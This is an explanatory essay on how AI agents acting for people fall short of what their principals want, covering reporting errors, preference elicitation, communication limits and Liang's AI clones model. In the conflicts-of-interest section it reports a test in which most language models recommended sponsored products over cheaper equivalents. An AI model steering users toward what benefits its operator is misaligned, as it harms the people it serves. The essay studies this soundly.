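# Complex preferences, reporting errors and delegated decisions

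## What an agent has to know about the person it acts for

When a person delegates a decision, that person is the principal, and whoever or whatever decides for them is the agent. Travel agents, estate agents and stockbrokers have long done this work. AI agents, software systems that can search, negotiate and pay for things on a person's behalf, have started to do some of it. An agent can serve the principal only as well as it knows what the principal wants, and most of that knowledge comes from what the principal has said or done. Research on how that knowledge falls short draws on economics, computer science and philosophy.

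*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It followed the instruction, but the traveller would have wanted to avoid that layover and had not ruled it out.

### Delegation in four steps

Four steps lead from the traveller's wishes to the ticket. The traveller has preferences over flights and reports some of them, here in a single sentence. The agent interprets the report as a target it can search for, then picks the flight on sale that does best on that target. The target is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the traveller wants, and in this case it was only the fare. The agent picked well by that measure, but an agent better at finding low fares might have picked a flight with an even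 worse layover.

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe delegation to AI agents as an arrangement in which "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means". The flight shows why that division is hard to keep. The agent treats the layover as a means of getting someone to Washington cheaply, but the traveller has to spend a day and a night in an airport and cares about that for its own sake. Principals also care in this way about many other choices they would call details.

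The gap between the traveller's preferences and the report that reaches the agent is a reporting error. The word "error" is a little misleading, since the traveller wrote nothing false. They did want a cheap flight, but the report left out the other things they wanted.

### Preferences, value and loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. "I would take the four-hour layover over the two-hour one to save $500" expresses a preference in this sense, but "I like short layovers" does not, because it doesn't compare options. Ranking all the options from best to worst gives a preference ordering, and a utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

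An attribute is a feature of an option that the principal may care about, such as a flight's fare. The dimension of a decision is the number of attributes that independently affect how much the principal values an option. If total journey time rises and falls with the layover on every flight for sale, the two are not independent, and listing both adds little to the problem.

The table below uses invented numbers for the traveller's case. Suppose the traveller would pay at most $3,000 for the trip with no layover, $30 to avoid each hour of layover, and $150 for the right to a refund. A flight is then worth $3,000, minus the fare, minus $30 per hour of layover, plus $150 if the ticket is refundable.

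| Flight | Fare | Layover | Refundable | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,100 | 31 hours | No | $970 |
| B | $1,350 | 4 hours | No | $1,530 |
| C | $1,900 | 2 hours | Yes | $1,190 |

The traveller prefers B to C and C to A. The agent looks only at the fare and buys A. Loss is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen, so here it is $1,530 minus $970, or $560. The traveller saves $250 on the fare but gives up 27 hours that they value at $810.

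That figure can't be calculated from an ordering alone. Any three numbers that rank B first, C second and A third represent the same ordering, and they could make the loss look tiny or enormous. Measuring a loss requires a scale on which the gaps between options mean something. The table uses money as that scale. This assumes that the traveller trades hours for dollars at a constant rate, which real travellers at hour 28 may not do.

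The table also assumes that the traveller's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two flights the traveller either prefers one or values them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often lack complete preferences and often do not need them. Some gaps close on reflection because the person already had a ranking but had not worked it out. Others could close in several ways, with nothing yet to settle which, and a few may never close, as when a person cannot weigh environmental damage against money. Asking more questions may not fix this. A good question can bring out a ranking the person already has, but if there is no ranking yet, the wording of the question may supply one.

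Economists also usually assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z. The encyclopedia entry retells an example by the philosopher Schumm in which several attributes break this rule. A person chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls seem equally good. In the same way, they prefer box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. No box is best, so there is no loss to calculate, and an agent could not work out which box to buy even from a perfectly accurate report.

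Elicitation is finding out a principal's preferences, either by asking them or by watching them. A stated preference is what a principal says they want, in words, ratings or rankings. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, so that by definition people would always want what they chose. Economists have largely not followed him. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five things that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

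The traveller's booking history is also a report, and it can mislead, since an employer's booking tool may have chosen most of those flights by default. Ellis and Huang, whose experiment compares written instructions with past choices as inputs to an AI agent, observe that a stated preference can in principle be as precise as one likes, while a limited number of choices usually cannot identify a preference exactly. However, people may not be able to write such a precise statement.

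### Articulation limits and synthesis limits

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 book chapter on how AI agents could change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may fail to work out what its principal wants. The first is articulation limits, which means the principal cannot state their preferences fully or consistently. In the chapter's example, asking a viewer to rank every title in the Netflix catalogue would be impractical even if the viewer could do it. The second is synthesis limits, which means the agent misreads what the principal did state, through either a bad inference or hallucination, the tendency of language models to make baseless claims.

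Articulation limits are easy to see in the flight case. The traveller said nothing about layovers. Even if they had, they would still have needed to mention connections on separate tickets, changes of airport across a city at midnight, and transit countries that require a visa. Nobody lists all of these, and most people could not if they tried. Inconsistent reports are just as common, as when a traveller writes "no layover over ten hours" but would accept twelve for $600 off.

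Synthesis limits would instead show up in how the agent interprets the report. Suppose the traveller had written "cheapest flight, but nothing with a crazy layover", and the agent took "crazy" to mean more than 36 hours. The report included the relevant attribute, but the agent set the wrong threshold. Or suppose the agent rejected Flight B for leaving at 4 p.m. because it assumed the traveller insists on morning departures, which the traveller never said.

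Ellis and Huang present the flight story as a case of a principal who failed to articulate what they wanted. But a human travel agent who heard "cheapest flight" would probably have guessed that 31 hours in transit was unwelcome, or would have called to check. On that view, the instruction was adequate and the agent misread it. Whether we blame the principal or the agent depends on how much we expect an agent to supply from general knowledge of people, and that expectation rises as agents improve. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild argues instead that an agent's inability to infer preferences is often not the agent's failure, because the principal's own understanding of what they want is imprecise, latent or still changing. He also argues that agents should be compared with the person or broker who would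 otherwise do the job, not with a near-omniscient ideal. His point about baselines seems right and applies to every measurement of agents' mistakes, but the traveller's loss is the same whichever baseline is used.

### Home sellers and home buyers

How much a person has to tell an agent depends on the decision. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know only how the seller trades one against the other. A buyer may care about location, commuting time, schools, safety, size, layout, style, age, price and future resale value, among other things. They observe that most people find it easier to decide whom to sell their house to than which house to buy.

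The chapter concludes from this that when preferences are high-dimensional, "even small errors in reporting can propagate", which makes the agent's task inherently harder. It supports this by citing Liang (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, a theoretical model of search by imperfect AI copies of people. The chapter also expects dimension to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents, presumably with sellers' agents arriving before buyers' agents, but gives no adoption figures to support this.

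This description of sellers is a little too simple. A seller who needs to stay in the house until June, or who distrusts offers that depend on a mortgage, has preferences over more than two dimensions. Still, few people would doubt that buyers have more to explain.

The chapter's own section on demand raises a bigger difficulty for the prediction. It lists the markets where AI agents should be adopted first, including job search, dating, college admissions and real estate, and it mentions home buying by name. The reasons it gives are high stakes, vast numbers of options and the effort of evaluating each one. These markets are largely the high-dimensional ones. The long list of attributes that makes a buyer's wishes hard to convey also makes the search exhausting and help valuable.

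Rothschild distinguishes between assisting with a task and transacting on the principal's behalf, which may reconcile the two passages. If an agent picks ten houses for a person to view and misjudges six, the person wastes a few afternoons, but if the agent has authority to sign the contract, a single misjudgment can commit the person to the wrong house. If this is right, dimension should predict how much authority people give to agents better than it predicts whether they use agents at all.

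### Conflicts of interest

Economists have a large literature on the principal-agent problem, but it mostly concerns a different case from the traveller's. In the standard version, as Shahidi and colleagues describe it, the principal's preferences are known and the agent has interests of its own, so the difficulty is to write contracts or set incentives that stop the agent from shirking. Ellis and Huang call the traveller's predicament a new form of the problem, in which things go wrong even though the agent has no interests of its own.

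The agent might have bought Flight A because the traveller forgot to mention layovers, or because the company behind the agent earns a commission from the airline. Cheong and colleagues compare the second case to a broker who steers a client toward the property that pays the higher fee. They cite a test of 23 language models in which the majority recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Disclosure rules and liability can address a commission but not a forgotten preference, and a longer, more careful instruction would not stop an agent from favouring the airline that pays its company.

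Self-interest is hard to identify from outcomes alone. Earlier studies had found that real estate agents sell their own houses at a premium, and had interpreted this as agents exploiting what they know. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, found the same premium, 3 to 4 per cent, in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it dissipated when they added information drawn from text about the properties. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), reports the same result. At least in those two cities, the apparent self-interest largely reflected features of the houses that affected their price but were missing from the earlier estimates.

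### Three questions for the evidence

Whether to believe the claim about small errors depends first on how large reporting errors are. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers usually compare a person's report with their later choices. One common measure is the match rate, the share of a person's choices that an agent acting for them predicts correctly. The match rate is useful, but it doesn't measure loss, because an agent that is wrong only when two flights are almost equally good can have a poor match rate and do little harm.

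An error in what the traveller reports matters here only if it changes which flight the agent buys. Suppose the traveller had told the agent about all three attributes but put the cost of a layover at $15 an hour, half the true figure. The agent would still have bought Flight B, and there would have been no loss. If the traveller had said $5, the agent would have bought Flight A, and the loss would have been the full $560. The choice switches at a little over $9. Anyone who claims that small errors propagate has to address how often real decisions are close to such a switching point, and whether more attributes bring them closer.

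Another question is whether anyone can correct the errors with reasonable effort. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices a buyer favouring houses with large windows near parks, and suggests that the buyer may want natural light and green space. They also want agents to learn to defer, which means returning a decision to the principal. One message before the agent bought the nonrefundable ticket would have saved the traveller $560. But each message takes some of the effort that delegation was supposed to save, and an agent that does not know what its principal cares about may not know which message to send.

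## Why preferences over many attributes cannot be reported in full

Two prices were enough to tell an agent how the Melbourne traveller would trade fares against layovers and refunds. A house buyer might need a handful of numbers or a million to give an equally complete account, depending on how the attributes of a house combine in the buyer's mind.

### Counting the options

Suppose there are twenty attributes that a house either has or lacks, such as a garage, a garden or a station within walking distance. Each attribute doubles the number of possible houses, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576. A buyer could in principle rank them all by answering questions of the form "this one or that one?" Each answer at best halves the number of rankings still possible. Since N options can be ranked in N! ways, the buyer needs at least log₂(N!) answers, which here is a little over 19 million. At five seconds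 a question, eight hours a day, every day, this would take more than nine years.

A principal who delegates usually gives instructions before anyone knows which options will be available, so the report has to cover whichever ones turn up. A buyer choosing among three houses already for sale doesn't need a full ranking, because two comparisons are enough to find the best.

The usual way to shorten the report is to assume that each attribute adds a fixed amount to a house's value, whatever else the house has. The value of a house is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, where each x is 1 if the house has the attribute and 0 if not, and each w is the weight the buyer puts on that attribute. Twenty weights determine the ranking of all million houses. But if a buyer would pay $20,000 for a garage, or $20,000 for a nearby station, and would hardly use the car if the station were close, the additive report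 overvalues every house that has both.

A report with one number for each of 20 attributes cannot show how the value of one attribute depends on another. Adding a number for each of the 190 pairs fixes this, but the report grows to 210 numbers and still cannot capture preferences that depend on three attributes together. For example, a buyer whose father uses a wheelchair may care little about a ground-floor bedroom, an adjoining bathroom or a step-free entrance unless the house has all three.

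| What the agent assumes about the buyer | Numbers in the report |
|---|---|
| Each attribute adds a fixed amount | 20 |
| Pairs of attributes can also interact | 210 |
| Groups of three can also interact | 1,350 |
| Nothing | 1,048,575 |

The report in the last row has a number for every house except the one with none of the attributes, whose value is set to zero. The other reports are shorter only because the agent assumes part of what the buyer would otherwise have to report. Even twenty numbers may be hard to get, since most buyers have never put a price on a south-facing garden and would have to make one up.

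### Bundles and the worst case

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, examined whether a series of questions could replace the long report, with each answer used to rule out questions no longer worth asking. They studied auctions in which bidders want combinations of items, such as radio spectrum licences. A bidder's full preferences over L items consist of a willingness to pay for each of 2^L − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 items.

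Nisan and Segal proved that no procedure, however it orders its questions, can guarantee the allocation with the highest total value using less communication than one bidder's complete report. Any procedure that finds this allocation must also find prices at which each bidder would choose the bundle they get. With two bidders, almost any list of 2^L − 1 numbers is the only list of prices that works for some pair of valuations, so the procedure must be able to convey any such list. This holds even if every bidder answers truthfully.

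A delegated purchase can have the same structure. If only the principal knows what each combination of attributes is worth, and only the agent knows what each one costs, they are looking for the combination whose value most exceeds its cost, just as two bidders look for the best division of the items.

This is a worst-case result, based on the hardest preferences the bidders might have, and real bidders' preferences may require much less communication. Nisan and Segal also show that the average burden grows exponentially with the number of items for some probability distribution over preferences, but that distribution need not resemble any real population. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general either. It still takes exponential communication to guarantee a larger share of the possible gains than auctioning everything as one lot does.

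Bidders need to communicate much less if everyone knows in advance that their preferences belong to certain classes. When the items are substitutes in a strict technical sense, one price per item is enough to support the best allocation, and the bidders can find those prices quickly. When the items are identical, so that bidders care only how many they get, they can get as close as they like to the best allocation using a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of L. Under the milder assumption that each extra item adds less value than the one before, finding the exact best allocation still requires very extensive communication.

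A principal could shorten a full report by packing many numbers into a single very long one, but one small error could then turn it into a different person's report. Nisan and Segal rule this out by counting only codes in which a small error in the message cannot drastically distort its meaning.

### What past choices leave open

An agent that cannot get a full report can look at the principal's past choices. The basic result is a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed from it. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket, and a strict preference if the other costs less. Afriat proved that some utility function in which more is better explains a finite record of purchases and prices if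 and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict one. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

Take a shopper who spends $12 a week on tea and biscuits.

| | Price of tea | Price of biscuits | Packets of tea bought | Packets of biscuits bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 8 | 2 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 | 8 |

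Each basket would have cost $18 in the other week, so the shopper never had a choice between them. The record satisfies GARP, and an agent can learn from it that both baskets are at least as good as four packets of each, which the shopper could have bought for $12 in either week but did not. But if someone offers the shopper one of the two baskets as a gift, the agent cannot tell which to accept. Let t be the number of packets of tea and b the number of packets of biscuits. The smaller of t + 2b + 3 and 2t + b is a utility function that fits the record, and it gives the tea basket 15 and the biscuit basket 12. The smaller of t + 2b and 2t + b + 3 fits equally well and reverses the scores. Under both functions, nothing the shopper could afford in either week scored higher than what they bought.

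Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test such records for consistency, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without assuming a formula for the utility function. In the tea example, his approach can rank both baskets above four of each but cannot rank the two against each other. More purchases at other prices would reduce the number of baskets it cannot rank. With twenty attributes there are many more comparisons to cover, and few people buy enough houses to provide the data.

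GARP can also rule out any explanation of this kind. If the shopper had bought two packets of tea and five of biscuits in week 1, and five of tea and two of biscuits in week 2, each basket would have cost $12 when they bought it and $9 when they chose the other. Each would be strictly preferred to the other. Laboratory experiments often find people making such choices, and an agent that sees them has to decide which purchase, if either, was a mistake.

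### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

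A traveller who always buys the cheapest flight may care only about money and choose well, may hate layovers but never read past the fare, or may want the most expensive ticket and get every decision exactly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner (a way of turning preferences into choices). Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever an agent then does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

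Armstrong and Mindermann find that the natural response, preferring the simplest explanation, favours some very odd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The explanation "this person wants nothing and simply behaves this way" is short once the program contains the behaviour, and so is "this person wants only to behave exactly this way." An explanation that reverses both the person's wants and their competence is barely longer than the original explanation.

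The argument also requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than these empty ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They point out that a realistic account of human bias includes many details, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That shows the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people's behaviour roughly comes from wants and imperfect reasoning, the shortest program that reproduces it may well model both. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, because they must first specify the behaviour.

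The argument may also rule out too much. Someone could replace the laws of physics with a bare list of everything that happens, yet physicists get a long way by preferring simple theories. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent, which may predict perfectly that the traveller will overlook the layover and still not know whether to overlook it on their behalf. Simplicity is also a weak reason to reject the reversed explanation, which may be only a few symbols longer, and which version is shorter could depend on the programming language.

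In daily life, nobody believes that a traveller who keeps choosing cheap tickets really wants expensive ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Their result therefore limits an agent that starts from behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations. A designer can rule out the reversed preference by building in the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. It is less clear what to assume about a 31-hour layover, which one observer would call thrift and another an oversight. Asking the traveller helps only if the agent also assumes something about when people mean what they say.

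### How contracts cope with gaps

People have long delegated to each other without complete reports. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions given to an AI agent with a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, because thinking and drafting cost money, and because courts cannot verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

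Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker who is also paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by implied terms. The worker knows that the employer could charge them for the breakage or fire them, that other people might hear about it, and that they would feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract, and both sides relied on this when they agreed to such a short one.

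To fill gaps in the same way, an AI agent would have to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn in a particular setting, and treat that condemnation as a reason not to take them even though nobody can fire or shame it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers could achieve this by listing the norms, which would be as infeasible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. Language models learn from text that contains many such norms, so a current agent starts with far more of this knowledge than the robot had.

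However, norms fill only the gaps that are the same for everyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a separate research programme from learning an individual's preferences. An agent can learn from custom that a stranded passenger will be unhappy, but not whether this traveller would sit through twelve hours in Doha to save $600. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) extend the contract analogy to shopping on a person's behalf, where they consider it generally infeasible to specify preferred choices among options with many attributes. They regard how to handle the remaining gaps as a design choice, and leave open how agents should fill them and when agents should defer.

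### The case for short reports

A principal may not need to give the complete report discussed so far. If only three of the twenty attributes matter to a buyer, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and in principle eleven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the right one. The weights on those attributes can be rough, as the traveller's could have been. Defaults can also replace reported weights. An agent that assumed a typical dislike of long layovers would have bought the traveller the right ticket without any report about layovers.

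This description seems to fit many everyday purchases, but it fits least well for people with unusual needs. A default based on typical buyers would miss the house a wheelchair user needs, and the wheelchair user also has the most to explain. An agent that does not know which three attributes matter also depends on the principal to mention them, and leaving one out can do much more harm than misjudging its weight.

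Researchers could test whether short reports are enough by asking people to choose among many houses or flights that differ on about twenty attributes. They could fit models with three weights, twenty weights and the full 210 numbers to some of each person's choices, then have each model pick from new options and measure the loss. If the three-weight model's picks were worth almost as much to people as the others', short reports would be enough for that decision. Testing a model that uses only the population's typical weights would show how much defaults achieve alone. The results for the worst-served tenth of people would matter as much as the average, because the average loss can be small even when a few buyers get a house they cannot use.

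Such a test would still miss any attribute the researchers forgot to list, because that attribute would be missing from all the models, including the one with 210 numbers. To catch those omissions, the researchers would have to show people the actual houses the models picked and record which ones they turned down and why.

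## How a small reporting error changes the option chosen

When an agent picks the option that scores best on the weights it receives, errors in those weights can cause only a limited loss. Under the reported weights, the agent's choice scored at least as well as the truly best option. The loss, which is the best option's lead under the true weights, therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the errors changed the gap between the two scores. To calculate that amount, multiply the error in each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, then add the results.

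The Melbourne traveller's Flights A and B differ by 27 hours of layover. A report at the switching point of $9.26 an hour is $20.74 an hour too low. Over 27 hours, that error comes to $560, which is the whole loss. A report $5 an hour too low could cost the traveller at most $135.

A small error in one weight does little harm unless the options differ greatly on that attribute, but small errors in a hundred weights can add up.

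### Errors in many weights

In an invented example, each house has k attributes, which vary independently across houses and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The squares of the buyer's weights sum to one, so house values also have a standard deviation of one. The agent receives each weight with an independent random error of typical size 0.1.

The k errors form a vector of length about 0.1√k. Because they are random, this vector is roughly at right angles to the vector of true weights, which has length one. By Pythagoras, the vector of reported weights has length about √(1 + 0.01k), and the agent's scores have a correlation of about 1/√(1 + 0.01k) with the buyer's values. The agent secures a share of the attainable gain equal to that correlation, where the attainable gain is the average advantage of the best house over one picked at random. This share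 does not depend on how many houses the agent searches.

| Attributes | Share of the attainable gain | Pairs of houses the agent ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 6% |
| 25 | 89% | 15% |
| 100 | 71% | 25% |
| 400 | 45% | 35% |

With four attributes, the agent misranks 6 per cent of pairs of houses but loses only 2 per cent of the gain, because the two houses in a misranked pair tend to be about equally good.

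An error of 0.1 becomes large relative to the weights as the number of attributes, k, grows, so the table does not confirm that small errors propagate. Because the squares of the weights sum to one, a typical weight is 0.5 with four attributes, 0.1 with a hundred and 0.05 with four hundred. In the last row, the typical error is therefore twice the size of the weight. If each error is instead 10 per cent of the weight it applies to, the agent secures about 99.5 per cent of the gain at any k. The effect of adding attributes therefore depends on whether the errors shrink with the weights.

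When a buyer rates the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10, the typical error in each rating probably stays the same size as the list gets longer. Someone who is usually off by half a point will be off by half a point on a long list too, at least until they get bored.

Errors are less likely to shrink when the agent has to estimate the weights from a limited record. Suppose the buyer rates some houses, the random noise in those ratings is as large as the spread in the houses' true values, and the agent fits the weights by ordinary regression. The agent needs about 100 more ratings than there are attributes to bring the typical error down to 0.1. If the buyer cares about 100 attributes, that means about 200 ratings, and the agent still secures only 71 per cent of the gain. Securing 98 per cent would take about 2,600 ratings.

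Such an agent might do better to ignore the estimated weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found that formulas with equal weights, or even random weights with the right signs, often predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges did. In the house example, if the buyer's true weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, an agent that weights every attribute equally gets about 87 per cent of the gain, even with hundreds of attributes. With errors of 0.1, equal weights do better than the reported ones once there are more than about 33 attributes.

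Someone still has to choose the attributes and know which direction is better for each. Crude weights also work best when options that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others, but in markets the opposite is often true. Cheap flights tend to have long layovers, and houses near a station cost more. Suppose two attributes deserve equal weight, but the report sets one weight 10 per cent too high and the other 10 per cent too low. If the attributes are independent, the agent secures 99.5 per cent of the gain. If their correlation is −0.9, so that an option good on one is nearly always bad on the other, the agent secures 92 per cent. A wrong weight does most harm in this second case because the options are close in overall value but differ widely on each attribute.

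### Scores that promise too much

Errors also make the chosen option look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three flights are equally good and an agent estimates the value of each with an unbiased error of about $100. The agent picks the flight with the highest estimate, which on average is about $85 too high, because picking the highest estimate favours flights whose value the agent has overestimated.

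In the house example with k attributes, the agent's score overstates the chosen house's advantage over an average one by a factor of 1 + 0.01k. The advantage looks 25 per cent larger than it is with 25 attributes, and twice as large with 100. The buyer is still better off than with a random house, but may rely on the score when deciding whether to stop looking, how much to bid or whether to sell their current home.

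Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, which pulls high estimates down. If the agent knows all the houses equally well, this lowers the high scores but doesn't change the ranking. If it knows some houses much less well than others, the ranking can change, because uncorrected scores favour the houses with the largest errors.

### Search by imperfect copies

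Shahidi and colleagues base their claim about small errors on Liang, whose model has no weights to report. The principal has an ideal, and an option is worse the further it is from that ideal in any direction. The agent misjudges both the options and the principal.

Liang's main example is a dating platform. Each person is a point in k-dimensional space, where each dimension is a personality attribute such as punctuality or style of humour. In the model, the searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius one, everyone else is scattered evenly through the ball, and the searcher wants whoever is closest. A person's AI clone is their true point plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ in each attribute. Liang also applies the model to a family that imperfectly describes its ideal home to an AI system, which then imperfectly evaluates the houses on offer.

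The searcher can meet m people at random, judge each one perfectly and choose the closest. Or they can join a platform that compares their clone with the clones of n other people and matches them with the person whose clone is closest to theirs. The question is how large m must be for the meetings to beat the platform, however large n becomes.

With one attribute, the closest of m people the searcher meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away. A large enough platform will find a clone that exactly matches the searcher's own, but the clones match only because their errors cancel the real distance between the two people, which still averages about 0.056 when σ is 0.05. Meeting seventeen people gives a slightly smaller average distance of 1/18, or about 0.0556.

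Proposition 1 extends this to any number of attributes. Enough meetings can bring the expected distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the noise keeps it from falling below a certain level however many clones are added. Some finite number of meetings therefore always gives a smaller expected distance than the platform. Theorem 1 shows that two meetings are enough to do so when k is large enough.

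The proof compares how fast three average distances approach one another as the number of attributes, k, grows. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so a random stranger is on average k/(k + 1) away. Meeting a second stranger and keeping the closer one reduces this by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k). Liang proves that people whose clones are closer are themselves closer on average, so a perfect clone match is the best the platform can offer. The true position of that match follows the same distribution as the combined noise of the two clones, cut off at the edge of the ball. With many attributes, the noise spreads so widely that the part inside the ball is almost uniform, and the perfect clone match is hardly better than a random stranger. Its remaining advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, so once k is large enough, meeting a second stranger reduces the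 average distance by more than the platform can.

Liang simulates a platform with 10,000 candidates rather than deriving how many attributes this takes. The second column below is calculated from the model with σ = 0.05, and the distances are averages from the simulation.

| Attributes | Error as a share of the spread between people on each attribute | Distance to the better of two people met | Distance to the platform's match |
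|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.335 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.868 | 0.366 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.971 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| 150 | 62% | 0.990 | 0.990 |

By the paper's formula for meetings, the platform is as good as about 55 meetings with 50 attributes and about three with 100. With 150 attributes, two meetings are enough to match the platform.

The figure of 150 is only a rough guide, because the simulation does not quite match its description. Liang gives the noise as σ² = 0.05, but the results fit σ = 0.05. With one attribute and σ² = 0.05, the average distance would be about 0.25 even on an infinite platform, far more than the 0.055 in the simulation. The pool also seems to have been larger than 10,000. With ten attributes, a flawless search of 10,000 people would find a match 0.379 away on average, and noisy clones cannot do better.

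The results depend on whether σ² or σ is 0.05. If σ² is 0.05, a clone's total error at 150 attributes has a length of about 2.7, although nobody is more than 1 away from the searcher. Two meetings then beat a platform of any size once there are about 24 attributes. If σ is 0.05, the total error at 150 attributes has a length of about 0.6, and two meetings beat a platform of any size only once there are about 600 attributes.

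### What the clones imply for house buyers

On either reading, errors are no longer small once there are enough attributes for the theorem to apply. The noise in each attribute stays fixed, but people differ less on each attribute as the number of attributes grows, because the radius of the ball is also fixed. The same thing happened in the house example with fixed errors of 0.1. If a clone's total error instead stayed at a tenth of the radius, someone whose clone matched perfectly would be only about 0.14 away, even with hundreds of attributes. A large enough platform would then beat any fixed number of meetings, but it would have to be extremely large. At 150 attributes, finding one person within half the radius takes about 10^45 candidates.

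In this model, the choice also matters less when personality has many attributes, because hardly anyone suits the searcher much better than anyone else. At 150 attributes, a second meeting improves the match by only about 0.003. Even a flawless search of 10,000 people would find someone 0.937 away, compared with 0.993 for a random stranger. A buyer who hated six houses and then felt at home in the seventh has some reason to doubt that the same is true of houses.

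The weighted list of attributes gives a very different result. With errors of 0.1 in each weight, an agent that searches 10,000 houses does better than someone who picks the better of two houses viewed at random, as long as there are fewer than about 4,600 attributes. A few houses are much better than average however many attributes there are, so even an imperfect search for them helps a lot.

Shahidi and colleagues listed ten attributes that a house buyer might care about. With that many, the simulated platform's match is less than half as far from the searcher as the better of two meetings. The errors would have to be much larger to reverse the conclusion. If σ² were 0.05, four viewings would beat any platform at ten attributes, but the error in each attribute would then be more than three-quarters of the spread between houses. Liang's theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that small errors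 defeat an agent working for a buyer like the one in the chapter.

Liang likewise says her theorem matters only if people value alignment on many traits and cannot predict those traits from a few core ones. She reads studies that tried to predict romantic compatibility from long lists of traits as a sign that a person's complexity does not reduce to a few traits. She leaves for later work cases where some attributes count more than others or matter only past a threshold, which seems normal for houses. She also shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, more accurate clones can reduce the distance to zero, even though a larger pool cannot. Hadfield and Koh describe the model as mainly an attempt to set an upper limit on the value of AI representations of people.

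Most buyers who use an agent would still view a few houses before choosing one. Liang conjectures that using a platform to draw up a shortlist of people to meet adds little when the number of attributes, k, is large, because the people on it are then close to a random sample. But at 50 attributes, a single match from the platform is worth dozens of meetings, so a shortlist should help a lot.

In an extension, Liang divides candidates from the same population into a data-rich group with accurate clones and a data-poor group with noisier ones. In a very large pool, the searcher's match is more likely to be data-rich, and the probability approaches one as the number of attributes grows. If the searcher and the data-rich candidates have errors of 0.05 per attribute and the data-poor candidates have errors of 0.10, the match is data-rich 61 per cent of the time with one attribute and 99 per cent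 with ten.

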